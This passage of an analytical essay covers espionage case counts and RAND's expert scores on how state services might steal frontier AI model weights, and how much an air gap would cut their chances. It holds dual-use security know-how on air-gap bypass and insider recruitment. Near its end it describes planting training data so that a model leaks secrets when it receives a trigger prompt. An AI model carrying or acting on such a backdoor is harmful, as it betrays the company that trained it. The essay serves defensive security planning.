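The CSIS list has one entry, dated March 2021, for Hafnium's attack on Microsoft email servers, which affected more than 30,000 organisations. But it has five for the Jiangsu bureau's aviation campaign, covering Xu's attempts to recruit experts, Ji's work for him, the charges against the hackers, a later report on the C919 and Xu's conviction. It also describes a break-in at NASA in identical words under both April 2005 and April 2006. If CSIS counted every victim as a case, Hafnium's attack alone would add more than a hundred times as many cases as the list has now, and nearly all known cases would be remote hacking.

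Counts usually put an operation that combines routes under one heading. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of European and North American aerospace companies*, an entry in a tracker of hacking incidents, treats the whole C919 campaign as one incident and does not mention the two employees in Suzhou who helped the hackers. CSIS lists a May 2008 case in which Chinese officials put spyware on the US commerce secretary's laptop during a trade mission. Somebody presumably had to get close to the laptop, but a count that separates only hacking from everything else would probably include this case under hacking.

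CSIS may have misclassified one case as hacking. An April 2019 entry says that Chinese hackers stole General Electric's turbine secrets, but the date and subject match the case against Xiaoqing Zheng, a GE employee accused of copying the files himself.

### How detection rates change the answer

Even a count with perfect definitions could give the wrong mix, because some kinds of theft are easier to detect than others. Suppose the public knows of 50 remote thefts and 50 that involved human sources. Dividing the known cases for each route by the share detected gives an estimate of the true number.

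If 100 thefts are known, 50 remote and 50 by human sources, the estimate of the true mix depends on how often each kind is detected. If victims and investigators detect 20 percent of remote thefts and 5 percent of thefts by human sources, there were 250 remote thefts (50 ÷ 0.20) and 1,000 by human sources (50 ÷ 0.05), so human sources account for 80 percent of the total. If the detection rates are reversed, there were 1,000 remote thefts and 250 by human sources, so 80 percent were remote.

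The mix depends only on the ratio between the two detection rates. Rates of 40 and 10 percent would halve both totals but leave human sources at 80 percent.

Much smaller differences in how likely cases are to become known would also matter. In the CSIS count, 46 percent of cases were hacking, and as a simplification we can treat all the others as human. If human cases are twice as likely as hacking cases to become known, hacking's true share is about 63 percent. If hacking cases are twice as likely to become known, it is about 30 percent. Nobody knows the real rates well enough to choose between these results. Eftimiades asked whether his 595 cases were 90 percent of the total or 10 percent.

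FBI figures suggest that public cases are a small part of what the government investigates. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in January 2022 that the bureau was opening a new case to counter Chinese intelligence operations about every 12 hours, or roughly 730 a year (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). The committee counted just over 60 Chinese espionage cases from February 2021 to December 2024, according to Highland County Press. If the FBI kept up that pace throughout the period, it opened nearly 50 investigations for each case the committee counted. Many investigations presumably find no spying, though, and the FBI's figure does not separate hacking from human sources.

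### Number and value

A count gives every case the same weight, however much the thief obtained. Lyons (2026) told a Senate committee that in 2011 the Chinese company Sinovel recruited an employee of American Superconductor to hand over source code. American Superconductor developed control software for wind turbines, and Sinovel was its largest customer, accounting for more than 70 percent of its revenue. The theft is one entry on the CSIS list, and so is an attack on New York's transport authority in which the hackers failed to reach any user data or information systems.

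A single hacking operation can also be worth more than many human ones. In 2018 Chinese hackers took 614 gigabytes of data from a US Navy contractor, including material on a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines, while some of the human cases on the list ended before the thief obtained anything.

Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, calls insiders the most damaging route. A count of cases can't test this claim, because hacking could be much more common and still do less damage. Testing it would require evidence of what the recipients gained from the material, like the productivity estimates for East Germany.

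### What the counts can support

The counts support the claim that hacking has not replaced human spying. CSIS lists cases of both in every year from 2008 to 2021. DCSA's reports also show that many approaches to American contractors require no break-in, so a company that looked only for hackers would miss them.

None of the counts can show what percentage of technical espionage is remote or human. Statements such as "most Chinese espionage is hacking" or "most of it involves insiders" are at best claims about known cases. Trends are just as uncertain. CSIS notes that the increase in cases after 2009 may partly reflect greater attention to the problem and a US government more willing to name China.

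The counts are also a poor guide to how a service would attack one well-guarded laboratory. Most of the known targets had ordinary networks connected to the internet, so the attackers could choose between hacking in and using an employee. These cases do not show what the same services would do if they could not hack in from abroad.

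## 2024 to 2026: how much of a top attacker's capability an air gap would remove

Past cases are a poor guide to attacks on isolated networks, so the main alternative is expert judgement. RAND (2024) asked specialists to judge dozens of methods attackers might use to steal model weights. RAND did not design the resulting scores to measure the value of an air gap, but they are a good place to start.

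### What RAND asked its experts

RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies, six government specialists in information security and only two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated how likely attackers at each of five levels would be to succeed with each method, commented on draft scores and then discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, so each published score roughly summarises the views of the experts who commented on that method.

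OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state service. In RAND's definition, the equivalent of up to about 100 people work on the operation for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. They have experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, and the state gives them help such as legal cover and access to intercepted communications. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these operations a year.

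OC5 operations are top-priority operations, and even those countries run only a handful of them. Each has the equivalent of up to about 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of what is publicly known, working for several years on a budget of up to $1 billion. By comparison, the NSA requested $651.7 million for its entire hacking project, GENIE, in 2013.

Scores run from 1 to 5, and each stands for a range of probabilities of success. A 1 means up to 20 percent, a 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent.

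For most methods, RAND told the experts to imagine an average technology company with only widely available security, such as multifactor authentication and commercial security software. A company willing to air-gap a training cluster would presumably have much better defences, so most of the scores are probably too high for it. For methods aimed at a particular defence, the experts assumed the victim had that defence.

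There is also some reason to doubt the probabilities. They are supposed to include the attacker's willingness to carry out the attack, yet OC5 gets a 2 for a military takeover. Taken literally, that score means a leading state would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of seizing an average technology company's premises by force to get its weights, which is hard to believe for an office in California. Some experts may have used the low scores to mean "possible but unlikely".

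### The score for crossing an air gap

Digital access to air-gapped networks, one of the 38 methods, scores 2 for a standard state operation (OC4) and 4 for a top-priority one (OC5). Finding and exploiting a zero-day scores 5 for both. If we treat the zero-day as the remote route into a connected network, an air gap lowers a standard operation's chance of success from over 80 percent to between 20 and 40 percent, but a top-priority operation's chance only to between 60 and 80 percent.

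This comparison is the closest RAND comes to a direct answer, but it is a rough one. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if stealing them would take several more steps. In describing the method, RAND also assumes plenty of traffic across the gap, for example on USB sticks, which is how most known breaches of air gaps worked. An OC5 operation should be less likely to succeed against a cluster with almost no traffic across its air gap.

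Isolated networks sometimes connect to the internet by accident. According to RAND, many networks classified Secret or Top Secret run automatic tests to see whether they can communicate with the internet. One expert said such networks did so unintentionally about 300 times a year, though it isn't clear whether that figure is for each network or all of them together. An attacker with malware already inside could wait for one of these connections.

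A service can also induce staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network. RAND describes attackers who disrupt something the organisation urgently needs, expecting a technician to attach such a device to find the fault. RAND's strictest recommendations forbid connecting outside devices even when a critical system is down. Managers might find that rule hard to keep while an expensive cluster sits idle.

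Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the study, said in a podcast interview that an air gap makes an attack a lot harder but is "definitely not impenetrable" (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

### Which methods an air gap affects

RAND groups its 38 methods into nine categories. The table counts the methods in each category that score 4 or 5, meaning a chance of at least 60 percent. RAND did not sort the categories as the last column does, so that column is a separate assessment. It assumes the company isolates its training cluster but keeps its offices online.

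| Category | Methods | Score 4 or 5 for OC4 | Score 4 or 5 for OC5 | Effect of an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 4 | 4 | Closed from a distance |
| Stealing or guessing passwords and keys | 4 | 3 | 4 | Closed from a distance |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 1 | Closed from a distance |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 1 | 2 | Narrowed, because copies may exist elsewhere |
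| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | 3 | 3 | Narrowed, because data and software still go in |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | 1 | 2 | Mostly untouched |
| Physical access | 7 | 2 | 5 | Untouched |
| Supply chain | 3 | 2 | 3 | Narrowed, because altered equipment cannot report back over the network |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 2 | 5 | Recruitment untouched, but the recruit has to carry the data out |

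"Closed from a distance" means that a hacker abroad can't use the method against the cluster. He can't send malicious code to it or log in with a stolen password. The code and the password become useful again if an employee helps him or a USB stick brings in his malware. RAND points out that once an attacker has reached an isolated computer, running code on it is broadly similar to running code on a connected one.

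A thief who can steal a copy of the weights from an office server has no need to attack the air-gapped cluster. RAND's examples of stray copies include backups, files left over from training, and a copy that a researcher meant to keep only temporarily. RAND gives both OC4 and OC5 a score of 5 for exploiting such copies at an average company.

The company also makes some copies of the weights on purpose, to sell access to the model. RAND's strictest level of protection calls for a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use. RAND says companies will need new hardware to serve customers at that level of security. An air gap around the training cluster may therefore protect a model well until its release and do much less afterwards.

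The supply chain extends to equipment that has nothing to do with AI. RAND cites the hack of the American retailer Target, in which attackers got in through the heating and cooling system and stole financial information on 110 million customers. An air gap stops this kind of attack if the cluster shares no connection with such systems. It doesn't stop a supplier from delivering an altered chip or cable.

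An air gap is a better defence against OC4 operations than against OC5 ones, because the extra people, money and time in an OC5 operation mostly improve the methods that an air gap affects least. In the table's first five categories, which mostly rely on a network, the number of methods that score 4 or 5 rises only from 11 out of 20 at OC4 to 14 at OC5, since standard state operations (OC4) are already good at hacking an average company. In the last four categories, it rises from 7 out of 18 to 15.

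### Why a count is not a weight

The last four categories contain 18 of the 38 methods, or 47 percent, but this does not mean an air gap removes the other 53 percent of an attacker's capability.

The number of methods depends partly on how finely RAND divided them. Physical access has seven entries partly because RAND lists an armed break-in separately from a military takeover. If RAND had listed every common type of software flaw separately, hacking would have made up most of the list, even though attackers' hacking ability would be the same.

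Services also use some methods more often than others. The NSA preferred to break in remotely and used physical access when that failed. A service loses more capability when it is deprived of its usual method than when it is deprived of one it rarely uses, unless it has a good replacement for the usual one.

Finally, a theft usually combines several methods. If it takes three steps and each has an 80 percent chance of success, all three succeed only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). But a service with several complete plans is more likely to succeed than it would be with any one of them alone, because it needs only one to work. Adding up entries on a list doesn't account for either effect.

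### An invented example

Suppose a service wants to steal one model's weights and has a complete plan for each of the four routes. Remote intrusion has a 60 percent chance of success, a human source 30 percent, close access 10 percent and tampering with a shipment 10 percent. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that the routes succeed or fail independently.

Multiplying the chances of failure for each route gives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.23, so the service has a 23 percent chance of failing by every route and a 77 percent chance of succeeding by at least one. An air gap removes the remote route, and the overall chance of success then depends on what happens to the human route.

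| Situation | Remote | Human source | Close access | Supply chain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cluster | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Air gap, other routes unchanged | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43% |
| Air gap, service puts more effort into recruiting | 0 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 55% |
| Air gap, human sources had relied on the network | 0 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 31% |

Removing a route that works 60 percent of the time lowers the service's total chance of success by only 34 percentage points if nothing else changes, because another route would have succeeded in some of the same cases. As the last two rows show, the air gap removes 28 percent of the service's original chance if hackers and human sources are substitutes, and 60 percent if they are complements.

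The routes are unlikely to be independent, because a company that is careless about software updates may also be careless about vetting its staff. In the extreme case, the weaker routes work only against companies where the strongest route would also work, so the attacker's overall chance of success is that of the strongest route. That chance would be 60 percent with a network connection and 30 percent without one, so the air gap would remove half of it.

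The quality of the company's other defences matters even more. If the human route had an 80 percent chance of success, disconnecting the cluster would lower the attacker's total chance only from 94 to 84 percent. If careful vetting and supervision had already reduced that route to 5 percent, the total would fall from 69 to 23 percent. An air gap therefore helps most when a company has already reduced the risk from insiders. RAND similarly says that more protection in one category can't make up for gaps in another.

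### How many people have to be trustworthy

RAND gives OC5 a 5 for all five methods of human intelligence, which include bribery, extortion and training a loyal candidate to apply for a job. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that recruiters usually make up a story that fits what the employee already believes, rather than just offering money for betrayal. A recruiter might pose as an activist to someone who thinks AI should be free for everyone, or as a journalist to someone worried about its dangers. The recruiter then asks for small favours, which he can later use for blackmail.

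Nevo also gave an example of how quickly the risk grows as more people have access. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98 percent sure that any given one won't steal them. If the employees act independently, the chance that none of them steals the weights is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance of theft. With ten employees, the chance of theft would be 18 percent.

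The result depends heavily on the 98 percent figure, his guess at the most confidence an employer could have in each employee. At 99.9 percent, the risk with 50 employees is only about 5 percent. But the example explains why some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a limit unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

An air gap doesn't change how many of the 50 are willing to steal, but the company can limit what each of them can do alone. If copying the weights takes two people, at least two of the 50 must be willing to steal. On Nevo's figures, the probability of that is 26 percent. The two would also have to find each other, unless the same case officer had recruited both.

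### A terabyte and a conversation

According to RAND, the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, but would take about 250 years over a hidden channel that carries one kilobit a second. RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through such channels.

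But a terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the drive can write a gigabyte a second, copying takes about 17 minutes. An air gap forces the thief to carry the weights out, so success depends on whether he can attach a drive and get it past the guards. RAND's strictest security level requires that everybody who enters is supervised, that devices are inspected regularly, and that rules prevent even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

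Limiting how fast data can leave the machines has a similar effect and doesn't require complete isolation. To make stealing one terabyte take a year, the company would have to cap total output at about 250 kilobits a second. That is roughly 5,000 words of plain text a second, plenty for a small research team but far too little for a popular public service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They may have disagreed partly because they were imagining different systems.

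Know-how takes up much less space. A technique that takes 200 words to explain can be said aloud in less than a minute and a half, or sent as text through the same one-kilobit channel in about ten seconds. Even a training system of 50,000 lines of code is only about two megabytes, which the channel could carry in under five hours.

In their 2026 study of algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same attacker levels as the earlier RAND study. Twenty experts took part, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts consistently ranked human intelligence as the most important threat, including conversations in which employees unintentionally give away secrets. They also thought some methods, such as exploiting former employees or exposed passwords, were feasible even for amateurs.

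The study lists 44 methods for stealing insights, and 29 of them belong to the four categories that an air gap affects least, compared with 18 of the 38 methods for stealing weights. These counts again don't measure how much each method matters, and twenty people's opinions are modest evidence. But the conclusion that an air gap protects insights less than weights fits the cases of Fuchs, Xu Yanjun's questions to the GE engineer, and Ding, none of which needed a connection to an isolated machine.

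The study first recommends air-gapped networks for work on insights at the fourth of its five levels of protection, along with soundproof rooms and searches at the exit. The fifth level adds on-site housing and a ban on remote work. Isolating know-how as thoroughly as an air gap isolates a file might take measures this strict, and many researchers would probably work elsewhere rather than accept them.

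A thief can gain a lot from stolen insights. The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year behind needs nearly three times as much computing power for the same result. Stealing that year's ideas could save him most of the extra computing, if his engineers could apply them.

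### Where the experts disagree

RAND's experts agreed fairly well on basic security but much less on what would stop a state. Some thought RAND's third level of protection would be enough against every attacker. That level includes guarded data centres, tight limits on access and a programme to detect insider threats, but not a completely isolated network. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An air gap would be unnecessary on the first view and of little use against the most determined attackers on the second.

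Past operations make both extremes hard to accept. QTFY used zero-days to enter the networks of American national laboratories, which presumably have better security than an average company, so a connected network looks risky even with good defences. But the first attack on Natanz, though it eventually succeeded, faced serious obstacles. It took nearly three years to prepare and deliver, and one of the front companies behind it failed. RAND's position lies between the two extremes. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could use off-the-shelf products and standard methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

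Opinions also varied more about human, physical and supply-chain attacks than about ordinary hacking, and more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The high OC5 scores in the last four categories of the table are therefore among the least certain, although they matter most for judging an air gap. Few people have seen such operations, and those who have usually can't discuss them. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

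Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar divide over physical security. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals were worth the cost. Most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence veterans may know of cases unknown to the others, but they may overrate the methods of their own profession.

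### AI-assisted hacking

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. RAND marked seven of the 38 methods as likely candidates for very rapid change: social engineering (deceiving people into giving access), password cracking and all five attacks specific to AI. None of the seven is in the four categories that an air gap affects least.

AI models have become much better at programming since then, and a model that can help programmers find flaws can also help hackers find them. The effect on state espionage is hard to measure, because victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI model found the flaw used to break in. AI-assisted hacking could explain the rise in breaches through software flaws in Verizon's 2026 survey, but so could companies' delays in installing updates.

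If AI raises the chance of a successful remote intrusion from 60 to 90 percent in the invented example, the service's overall chance against a connected cluster rises from 77 to 94 percent, while its chance against an isolated one stays at 43 percent. The air gap then lowers the service's overall chance by 51 percentage points instead of 34. If AI instead helps the company find and fix its flaws before anyone uses them, remote intrusion becomes less likely to succeed and the air gap makes less difference.

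The change probably matters less for OC5 than for weaker attackers. A leading service already has skilled hackers and a supply of zero-days. Nevo notes that China requires researchers and companies with a presence there to report the flaws they find to the government, which he says passes them to its hackers. RAND already gives OC5 a score of 5 for all four ways of running unauthorised code at an average company, so AI can add much only against better-defended companies.

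RAND gives amateurs a 1 and skilled individual hackers a 2 for finding and exploiting a zero-day. AI could raise those scores a great deal, but it would not give these attackers a case officer or a team that can get into a building. An air gap would stop most of them, even if it only slowed a leading intelligence service.

AI may also help with the routes that remain, for example by handling early conversations with possible recruits. If that raised the human route's chance of success from 30 to 45 percent, the service's overall chance against the isolated cluster would return to 55 percent.

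AI might also help malware that can't receive commands across an air gap. Malware that included a small AI model could read the documents it found and select which ones to copy, rather than follow a rule fixed in advance. This is speculation, but a training cluster would at least have the chips to run such a model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe another risk, which security staff at leading AI companies consider a growing concern. An attacker could plant material in the training data so that the finished model reveals the company's insights in response to a particular prompt. The company itself would carry the data and the model across the gap, because the data has to enter the isolated cluster and the model has to leave it. The attack would be difficult because the planted material has to survive the company's filtering and the model has to learn secrets that the attacker has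 never seen.
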